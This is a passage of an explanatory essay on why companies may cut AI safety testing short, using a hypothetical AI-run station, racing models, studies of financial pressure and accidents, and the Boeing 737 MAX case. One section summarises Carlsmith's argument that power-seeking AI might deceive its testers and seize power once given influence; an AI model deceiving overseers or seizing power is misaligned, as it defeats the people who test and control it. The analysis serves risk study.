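This mistake raises the company's true expected cost by only $61 million, from $339 million to $400 million, while the expected harm to others doubles from $800 million to $1.6 billion. A few months without a disaster would not reveal the mistake. If the AI serves for ten years, the chance of getting through any six months without a disaster is about 99% whether the total risk is 10% or 20%.

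Halving p always shortens the best test by 6.9 months, unless that test was already shorter than 6.9 months. The same mistake would be less dangerous if directors counted all the harm, because they would test for 16 months and launch at a true risk of 4%.

The formula also depends on engineers finding and repairing faults. If they record an alarming decision in shadow mode but don't change the software, the risk at launch stays the same.

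The 23-month answer assumes that the AI's benefit to the public equals the company's revenue of $20 million a month. The benefit would be higher if the AI also prevented deaths that human controllers would have caused. If it were $100 million a month, the best test for everyone would last 6.9 months, the same as the company's own choice. If it were $10 million a month, perhaps because customers would have been almost as well served without the AI, the best test would last 30 months. The early launch is therefore wrong only if the public benefit is less than five times the revenue, and the company has an obvious interest in claiming that it is more.

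### Cash, deadlines and bonuses

Under the formula, the company waits as long as waiting is worth more than it costs, but a company can run out of money first. If the station company can meet its wage bill for only four more months without revenue from the AI, it has to launch, find a lender or close. Launching after four months carries a risk of 13.4%. A well-informed lender would fund the other three months, since they are worth more to the company than they cost. But a lender who cannot judge the test results may refuse. Owners of a company close to bankruptcy also have little left to lose, which has the same effect as a low L.

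A contract deadline can make an early launch the cheaper choice. The company's costs change slowly near the cheapest launch date, 6.9 months, so launching after three months would cost only $18 million more. If a customer's contract imposed a $20 million penalty, equal to one month's revenue, for missing a delivery date at month three, the company would save money by meeting the date. The risk at launch would then be 14.8%. If the penalty were $62 million for any delay, the company would save money by skipping live testing entirely.

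The person who chooses the launch date may also have different interests from the company. Suppose a manager gets a bonus only if the AI is in service by month three. Moving the launch from month 6.9 to month three adds 4.8 percentage points to the chance of disaster. On average, the manager still gains unless their personal loss from a disaster would be more than about 21 times the bonus. The disaster might also not happen for years, and the manager could be working somewhere else by then.

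Companies may also choose optimists without meaning to. Suppose five candidates want to run the AI programme, and each is equally likely to estimate the initial risk at half its true value or at double. The pessimists propose testing for 14 months, while the optimists would launch at once. If the board appoints whoever promises the earliest revenue, it will choose an optimist whenever at least one of the five is an optimist. The chance of that is 97%, even though the candidates as a group do not underestimate the risk.

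### Why strong reasons for caution may fail

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered the more extreme case of AI systems that can plan, understand how power works, and would seek it in ways their makers never intended. He similarly asked why anyone would deploy such systems if they are dangerous.

Carlsmith took the reasons for caution seriously. A robot that killed its owners' cats would not sell, so a company that could not prevent this would probably have no product. Carlsmith also cited an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had cost about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Some failures could even kill the people who decided to deploy the system, along with their families. He therefore expected even careless developers to test a system extensively, and did not expect them to deploy one that was plainly failing.

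He worried about systems that do well in tests. He divided the causes of a deployment decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system (roughly p and k) and what they stand to gain or lose (roughly R and L). Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are, and whether the tests resemble real use. The system may also deceive them. They stand to gain profit, power, prestige and the excitement of discovery, and they may also hope to cure diseases or solve other social problems.

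Carlsmith compared such an AI to a genetically engineered chimpanzee that is cleverer than people. Scientists keep it in a laboratory, where it designs vaccines in return for food. During a pandemic, people would feel great pressure to use its work and give it influence outside the laboratory, even if everybody knew that it might seize power when it got the chance. A successful test adds to this pressure by showing people what they are missing. The same could happen at the station if the AI performs so well in its first month of live testing that customers offer to pay twice as much for the service. Delay would then cost the company $40 million a month, while another month of testing would save it about $36 million, so the company would stop testing.

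Carlsmith also discussed externalities. He compared them to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter, but pointed out that a large AI disaster might hurt the decision-makers quickly and directly. That should make them more careful, though each launch might add so little to the total risk that they ignore it, even as the small risks add up over many launches.

When there are many developers, every one of them has to be cautious, and some will be overconfident. Carlsmith likened the result to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the prize is worth. But he also wrote that drug companies compete to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, and suggested that regulation and legal liability may be why. He identified ways caution could fail, but left how often they occur as an empirical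 question.

### The value of waiting

A company also has a selfish reason to delay, because it can learn something while it waits and change its plan. The launch-date formula omits this benefit because it fixes the date in advance. Economists call the right, but not the obligation, to invest later a real option.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applied the idea to firms deciding whether to adopt AI while the technology improves quickly. A firm can deploy now, run a small pilot, or wait. Deploying brings value immediately, but the firm cannot recover its setup cost, and its system may benefit from only part of any later improvement in AI. A firm that waits sees how good the next generation is and buys only if it is worth the price. A pilot costs less than deploying, teaches the firm's staff how to use AI, and still lets the firm decide later whether to buy.

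Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable in this model even if the expected rate of progress stays the same. A firm that waited can decline the next generation if it is poor and get the full benefit if it is excellent. A firm that deployed early gets the average either way. In one of Tewari's illustrations, where the installed system absorbs a fifth of future improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117 in the model's units, waiting is worth 0.014, and deploying now loses 0.098. If the system can absorb four-fifths, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

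Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. The model is purely theoretical, with figures chosen for illustration. It covers the risk of owning an outdated system but leaves out accidents, cash shortages and managers' incentives. Tewari accounts for competition only by subtracting a cost of being late from the value of waiting.

The reasoning still applies to the station, where the company would be waiting for news about faults. Suppose the engineers' 20% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a sound design with no risk and a seriously flawed one with a 40% risk, and that one month in shadow mode would reveal which is true. The company could then launch if the design is sound, or test for another 14 months if it is flawed. Its expected cost would be $259 million, compared with $339 million if it commits to launching after 6.9 months. Being able to change its plan would therefore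 save the company an expected $80 million, not counting the harm to others. It would get this saving only if it were willing to act on bad news, which a fixed delivery date may prevent.

### Does financial pressure make companies less safe?

The formula shows that financial pressure could lead a company to shorten testing. It is harder to find out whether this happens, because outsiders rarely see how much a company spends on safety. Researchers have therefore mostly compared companies' finances with their accidents.

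In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rate of each of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) the year before. She used the previous year's margin because the cost of a later accident could not have reduced it. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes in a given year.

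An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The margin of error was large, and the basic estimate was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A correlation like this could arise because good managers run airlines that are both profitable and safe. But when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, the estimated link became stronger and more precise, so lasting differences between airlines cannot easily explain it. She took this as support for a causal reading. Because this was not an experiment, something else that changed within an airline, such as a rapid expansion or new managers, could still have affected both profits and accidents.

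The link between lower profits and more accidents seemed strongest among smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect for the six largest, but the accident data were too sparse to establish that the two groups differed. The contrast was sharper in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. That result may partly reflect how willing airlines were to report incidents. Rose suggested that large airlines might differ because they could borrow more easily or were inspected more closely. She could not tell from her data whether the link was explained by a shortage of cash, limited liability or concern for reputation.

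Madsen later examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to a summary from BYU (Brigham Young University), found that they were safest when their results were far above or far below their profit targets. Each 10% deviation from the target was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Rose's model allowed only for risk that rose or fell steadily with profit, so it could not have detected a higher risk near the target. If Madsen is right, a company that can still just meet its target may be under more pressure than one that has already missed it.

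Evidence from other industries fits that idea. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel combined injury records from individual US workplaces with their owners' financial results. They compared firms that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Investors can punish even a small miss. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent, according to Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

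Firms that met or just beat the forecast had an injury rate roughly 12% higher than other firms. OHS Insider, which covers workplace safety, put the figures for 2002 to 2011 at about one worker in 24 injured, compared with one in 27. Among the firms that only just reached the forecast, injuries were higher where workloads had risen and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. Caskey and Ozel think staff worked faster or longer to reach the target and managers cut spending on safety, but they did not observe those decisions. The finding is a correlation, and a burst of orders could both lift a firm just over its forecast and rush its workers.

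The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised an employer's insurance costs by more, and among firms that did a lot of government business, which a poor safety record can jeopardise. In the launch-date formula, each of these would raise the company's own L. This pattern makes it more plausible that financial targets have an effect, although it does not rule out other explanations.

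*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially where internal oversight is weak, and suggests that analysts act as outside monitors. Analysts may therefore discourage neglect of safety in general while setting targets that encourage it near the end of a quarter.

These studies measure accidents rather than testing. Research on medical devices comes closer to the question of launching too soon. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They examined whether recalls were linked to a lack of clinical validation, meaning evidence of how a device performs with patients, or to the maker being publicly traded. Under the FDA's 510(k) procedure, a maker can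 often obtain clearance without a new clinical trial by showing that a device is similar enough to one already on sale.

The study covered 950 devices authorised up to November 2024, according to MedTech Dive. Sixty of them, about 6%, were recalled a total of 182 times. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Lee and colleagues found that most of the recalls involved devices that had no clinical validation and were made by publicly traded companies, and suggested that the 510(k) procedure may miss early failures.

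Both links are correlations from a cross-sectional study, which compared devices but did not track the effect of changing how they were tested. Publicly traded companies may sell more units of each device, or have better systems for noticing faults, and either could lead to more recalls. The study did not measure pressure from investors. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites an earlier review that found public reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the AI devices it examined, but a maker may have tested a device and kept the results private. Still, the timing of the recalls is suggestive, because a trial with patients might have caught a measurement error that came to light within months of a device going on sale.

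## What do rivals add to the pressure?

So far the station company has had the market to itself. Suppose a rival is building its own AI-run station, and customers who are ready to sign will go to whichever company can serve them. Each month of delay then costs the station company $20 million in expected contracts as well as $20 million in revenue, which doubles its monthly loss to $40 million.

Live testing is worth $40 million a month to the company when it begins, as it was before the rival appeared. Delay now costs the same amount, so the launch-date formula gives a best testing time of zero. The company launches after simulation alone, with a 20% chance of disaster. Testing for 6.9 months would raise its expected cost by $77 million.

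The lost contracts are a private loss. When a customer signs with the rival, the station company loses the money, the rival gains it, and the customer still gets a service. The two amounts cancel across society, so the best testing time for society stays at 23 months. This assumes that the rival's service is equally good and safe. If the rival's AI were more dangerous, society would lose whenever a customer moved to it, and if it were safer, society would gain.

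| Losses the directors count | Without a rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own $2 billion | 6.9 months, 10% risk | 0 months, 20% risk |
| The full $10 billion | 23 months, 2% risk | 16 months, 4% risk |

Even directors who counted all the harm would stop testing seven months too early, because the lost contracts are a real cost to them. Making the company pay for everything it destroys would therefore not fully undo the rival's effect.

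### Launching first to take the prize

In that example, the company loses contracts at a steady rate whatever date the rival chooses. Pre-emption is different because the first to launch wins a prize, so each company's best date depends on the other's. Suppose two identical station companies, each with the original delay cost of $20 million a month, want the same $50 million contract. If one plans to launch after 6.9 months, the other can take the contract by launching a week earlier, at almost no extra expected cost. The first company then has a reason to launch a week before that.

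Rivals stop undercutting each other's testing time only when launching early costs as much as the contract is worth, mostly in extra risk. This happens at about 18 days of testing. The winner is then no better off than the loser, who can go back to the 6.9-month plan. A contract worth $18 million would bring the launch forward to month three, and one worth more than $61 million would leave no live testing.

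*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

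Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain and the cost are equal when

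s = μ/(en)

If this safety level is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise they all choose this level, since none can do better by changing only its own choice. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

Teams that know more take more risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

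| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the danger can fall if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

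The results depend on strong assumptions. Precautions always slow a team down, and skipping them must give it a useful lead. If μ is at least *en*, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose complete safety. The first AI settles the outcome, so nobody can enter the market later with a better one. The teams choose once, and they have no customers or regulators. Skipping live testing would certainly save the station company time, but losing one contract would not put it out of business.

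### What if everyone would suffer from the disaster?

It seems natural that companies would slow down if a disaster would ruin them all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The AI is worth V to the winner and costs I to deploy. It works with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

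Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of working, deployment costs $100 million, a disaster would cost each player $2 billion, and the prize is $300 million. The leader expects to lose $260 million and the follower $400 million, so each player prefers to lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from $125 million to $625 million. If a disaster cost each player $10 billion, the region would extend to $2.6 billion, because the larger loss lowers the expected return from deployment without weakening either player's incentive to lead.

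A larger potential disaster can even make a player more eager to deploy first. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%, going first appears to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If a disaster would cost $2 billion, that reduction is worth $200 million, so the player would pay the $100 million deployment cost even if the AI earned nothing.

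The weak point is the assumption behind the follower's payoff that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately and with the same risk, so waiting can't prevent or even postpone the disaster. If one player's restraint might persuade the other to wait, the size of the disaster would again affect their decisions. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race starts, and a large enough shared loss can make mutual restraint stable.

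Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also include a large shared loss among five conditions that they think make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The others are trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if a rival breaks a promise to cooperate, and little to gain from breaking one's own. Their disagreement with Tan is over whether companies can observe and respond to each other before any of them launches.

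Most of the station company's loss would not be shared in Tan's sense. If its station were destroyed, the rival would still have its own and might gain some customers. The $2 billion that the company alone would lose is therefore still a reason for caution. In Tan's model too, players are less willing to go first when a penalty falls only on whoever deploys.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

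A company in a race may hurry because it wants its income sooner, because others would bear part of the harm, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these causes. It models three AI laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out the value of all three. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

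In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that set one pace for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint value, would extend that to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75% is much higher than the median estimates of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers.

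Gan separates the causes by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, the month must remove 0.25 percentage points of hazard to make up for receiving the income later. A racing laboratory requires another 0.50 points because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and another 7.5 because it is competing for the prize. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

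Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of competition that would make them do so. The 7.5 points attributed to competition are therefore whatever the other two causes could not explain, rather than a measured effect.

The contest's share of the extra danger also depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The two orders average 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44%.

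The station example has the same ambiguity. Removing the rival lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 10%. But if the directors count all the harm first, the risk falls to 4%, and removing the rival then lowers it only to 2%. The rival accounts for either ten or two of the 18 percentage points between 20% and 2%, depending on which cause is removed first, because each cause increases the effect of the other.

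In Gan's main scenario, adding laboratories speeds up the race and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four or five. One cautious laboratory does not help much. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule and its two rivals respond as they like, the chance falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

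Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the common pace if each published its capability research immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the two models share different information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how far ahead or behind they are, while in Gan's they receive the research itself, which removes the lead.

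Gan's model leaves out customer revenue during the race and holds safety effort fixed. It also can't produce the racing pace it assumes, however strong the contest, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

### Do people take more risks against a rival?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, describe a race in which teams can work safely or skip precautions and move faster. A team that skips them may lose everything it has gained, but this harms nobody else. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large. If the risk of that loss is below 33%, skipping precautions is better for the group as well as for the team. Above 78%, teams learn to work safely without outside pressure. They race unsafely against their shared interest only when the risk is between those levels.

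Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a similar race into an online game in which two participants each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, but a winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that would lose them all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

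Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60% and 90%. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10%. The paper's test statistics and regressions indicate that these participants chose Unsafe more often, although a figure caption states the opposite.

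Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who were behind also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe.

The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is the less certain of the two. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than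 others throughout, the effects of the rival's move and of falling behind both narrowly missed significance.

A game for small stakes can show whether a rival's move changes what people do when everyone plays by the same rules, but not how often a company would skip a safety test. The players risked only their own winnings, not harm to anyone else, and they had no engineers to object, no regulator and no reputation to protect. A company has months to think about its decision, but it may also have billions of dollars to gain. The experiment also had no group that played alone, so it can't show that competition made anyone less safe.

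### Rushed work in structural biology

Scientists who race to publish are closer to companies that race to launch, because their careers depend on the result. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. This field is unusually easy to measure because scientists deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they did the work and how well their model fits the experimental data.

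Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about a protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other to complete the higher-ranked structures, an increase of four percentage points. Scientists finished these more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

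Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why the structures of important proteins were of lower quality. When Hill and Stein allowed for complexity, the result barely changed. They also compared other scientists with publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Difficulty should have affected both kinds of scientist equally, but the link between a structure's promise and low quality was weaker in the publicly funded groups. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought it very competitive reported working faster and making fewer quality checks.

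The prize for winning these races is fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention. So people apparently rush even in races that, unlike Tan's example, aren't winner-take-all.

Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming about $120,000 each. Allowing for uncertainty about the price of a repeat widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. The station company's mistakes could be much harder to repair, since a failed launch could kill the crew.

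### When rivals compete on reliability

Competition can also encourage companies to test for longer. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, set out the standard economic argument that customers who know how safe each product is will avoid dangerous ones or pay less for them. In such a market, a company can lose sales to a rival with a safer product. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to protect.

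At the station, suppose customers can judge the AI's residual risk and would cut their orders by $20 million for each percentage point of it. Removing a point was already worth $20 million to the company, so it is now worth $40 million. Live testing is then worth $80 million a month at first, twice the delay cost with a rival, so the company goes back to testing for 6.9 months. It would test for 23 months only if customers cut their orders by $180 million a point.

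But customers would have to know the risk, and a few months without a disaster would not reveal it. Askell and colleagues expect this to be a general problem with AI. Buyers can't directly judge the safety of aviation software either, and a neural network's decisions are hard to explain. Even well-informed buyers may care only about their own safety. The possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 also endangered pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in which cars people bought.

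Askell and colleagues make a theoretical case that competition can act as a safeguard, but they don't measure how often it does. Their case fits loosely with Caskey and Ozel's finding on injuries at firms that do a lot of government business, where the customer may check the safety record.

Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is always an advantage. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for clearer rules. Some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If the rival launches first and its AI mishandles a fire, the station company can learn from the accident and correct its own AI before anyone depends on it.

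## Did commercial pressure cut testing short at Boeing?

Boeing was competing with a strong rival in both of its best-known recent failures, with Airbus on the 737 MAX airliner and with SpaceX on the Starliner crew capsule. Official investigators studied both programmes closely, so we can look for commercial pressure in Boeing's own contracts, emails and test records. The 737 MAX's flight-control software and the Starliner spacecraft followed rules that engineers had written in advance, so neither was a learning AI, but both were autonomous systems that people's lives depended on.

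Commercial pressure is documented when a contract, email or witness ties a particular decision to money or time. In other cases, investigators find a tight schedule and a bad decision, and infer that the schedule led to the decision.

### An airliner that needed no new simulator training

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with more efficient engines. American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets the following July. Boeing launched the 737 MAX a month later. It was an update of an aircraft that regulators first certified in 1967, and Boeing could bring it to market sooner than a new design.

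The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed official account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its language is fierce, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own documents.

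Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011, it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discount would have totaled at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option. Boeing agreed to these terms more than four years before the FAA decided what training to require.

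The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in a different position on the wing, and they made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). An aircraft stalls if its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too high. When that happened, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and if the pilots pulled it back up, MCAS could push it down again.

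The first design of MCAS had more protection. The New York Times reported in 2019 that it also needed a high g-force reading before it would act, because Boeing intended it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where a stall can happen without high g-force, and dropped the g-force requirement. According to The Seattle Times, the redesign also let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

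Hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

### The failure that pilots never met in a simulator

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds. Boeing engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone passed it to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share those documents.

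These simulator tests were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. Besides triggering MCAS, a failed sensor can make the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. A real crew would have to work out which alarm mattered while the nose was dropping. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not tested this combination on pilots before certification. It also had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign.

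The FAA might have asked for those tests if it had known more, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another raised the same concern after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot. Colleagues dismissed the concern, and the FAA never heard about it. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

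Knowledge about MCAS was scattered inside Boeing too. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also had not heard about the ten-second test.

On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew flying the same aircraft counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

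That December, the FAA estimated that without a repair to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The risk in any single month was fairly small because the estimate covered decades, and the FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and another 157 people died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

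### What the records tie to money

Several of Boeing's decisions have a reason on record.

| Decision | Reason on record | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: cut 2,000 hours of avionics regression testing | Lower costs | Less testing |
| 2013: reject a computer-based check on airspeed | Cost, and the risk of having to provide simulator training | None directly, but the aircraft lacked a safety feature |
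| 2013: describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Avoid cost and a "greater certification and training impact" | Less outside scrutiny |
| 2016: redesign MCAS without repeating the failure analysis | According to the FAA, the change did not affect the most critical phase of flight | Less analysis |

In the first three cases, Boeing's records mention money or training. Only the first is plainly a cut in testing. It removed 2,000 hours of regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, but the committee did not show that those hours would have covered MCAS. For the 2016 decision, which mattered most, the FAA gave The New York Times an engineering reason. Commercial pressure may have made that reason easier to accept, but this is an inference.

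The evidence of pressure on staff is strong. Programme leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and their general manager recalled a mantra about the cost of delay, "the value of a day". Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to schedule. The chief technical pilot, who had talked airlines out of simulator training, wrote to a colleague in 2017 that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money. In 2018, a factory supervisor asked a manager to halt production for safety reasons. The supervisor testified that the manager answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." That exchange was about production, though, and the fault in MCAS was in its design.

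Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and use the cutout switches. The safe flight on 28 October gives this some support, but that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, which airlines cannot count on. Boeing and the FAA also maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee accepted that the aircraft was compliant and concluded that the rules needed to change.

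In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA officials about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a deal that postponed prosecution. The department said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. In 2024, the department decided that Boeing had broken the deal, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. Boeing avoided a trial through a new $1.1 billion agreement in May 2025, and the judge dismissed the case that November over the objections of many of the victims' relatives. As a result, no criminal court has decided whether Boeing's schedule or costs affected its testing of MCAS.

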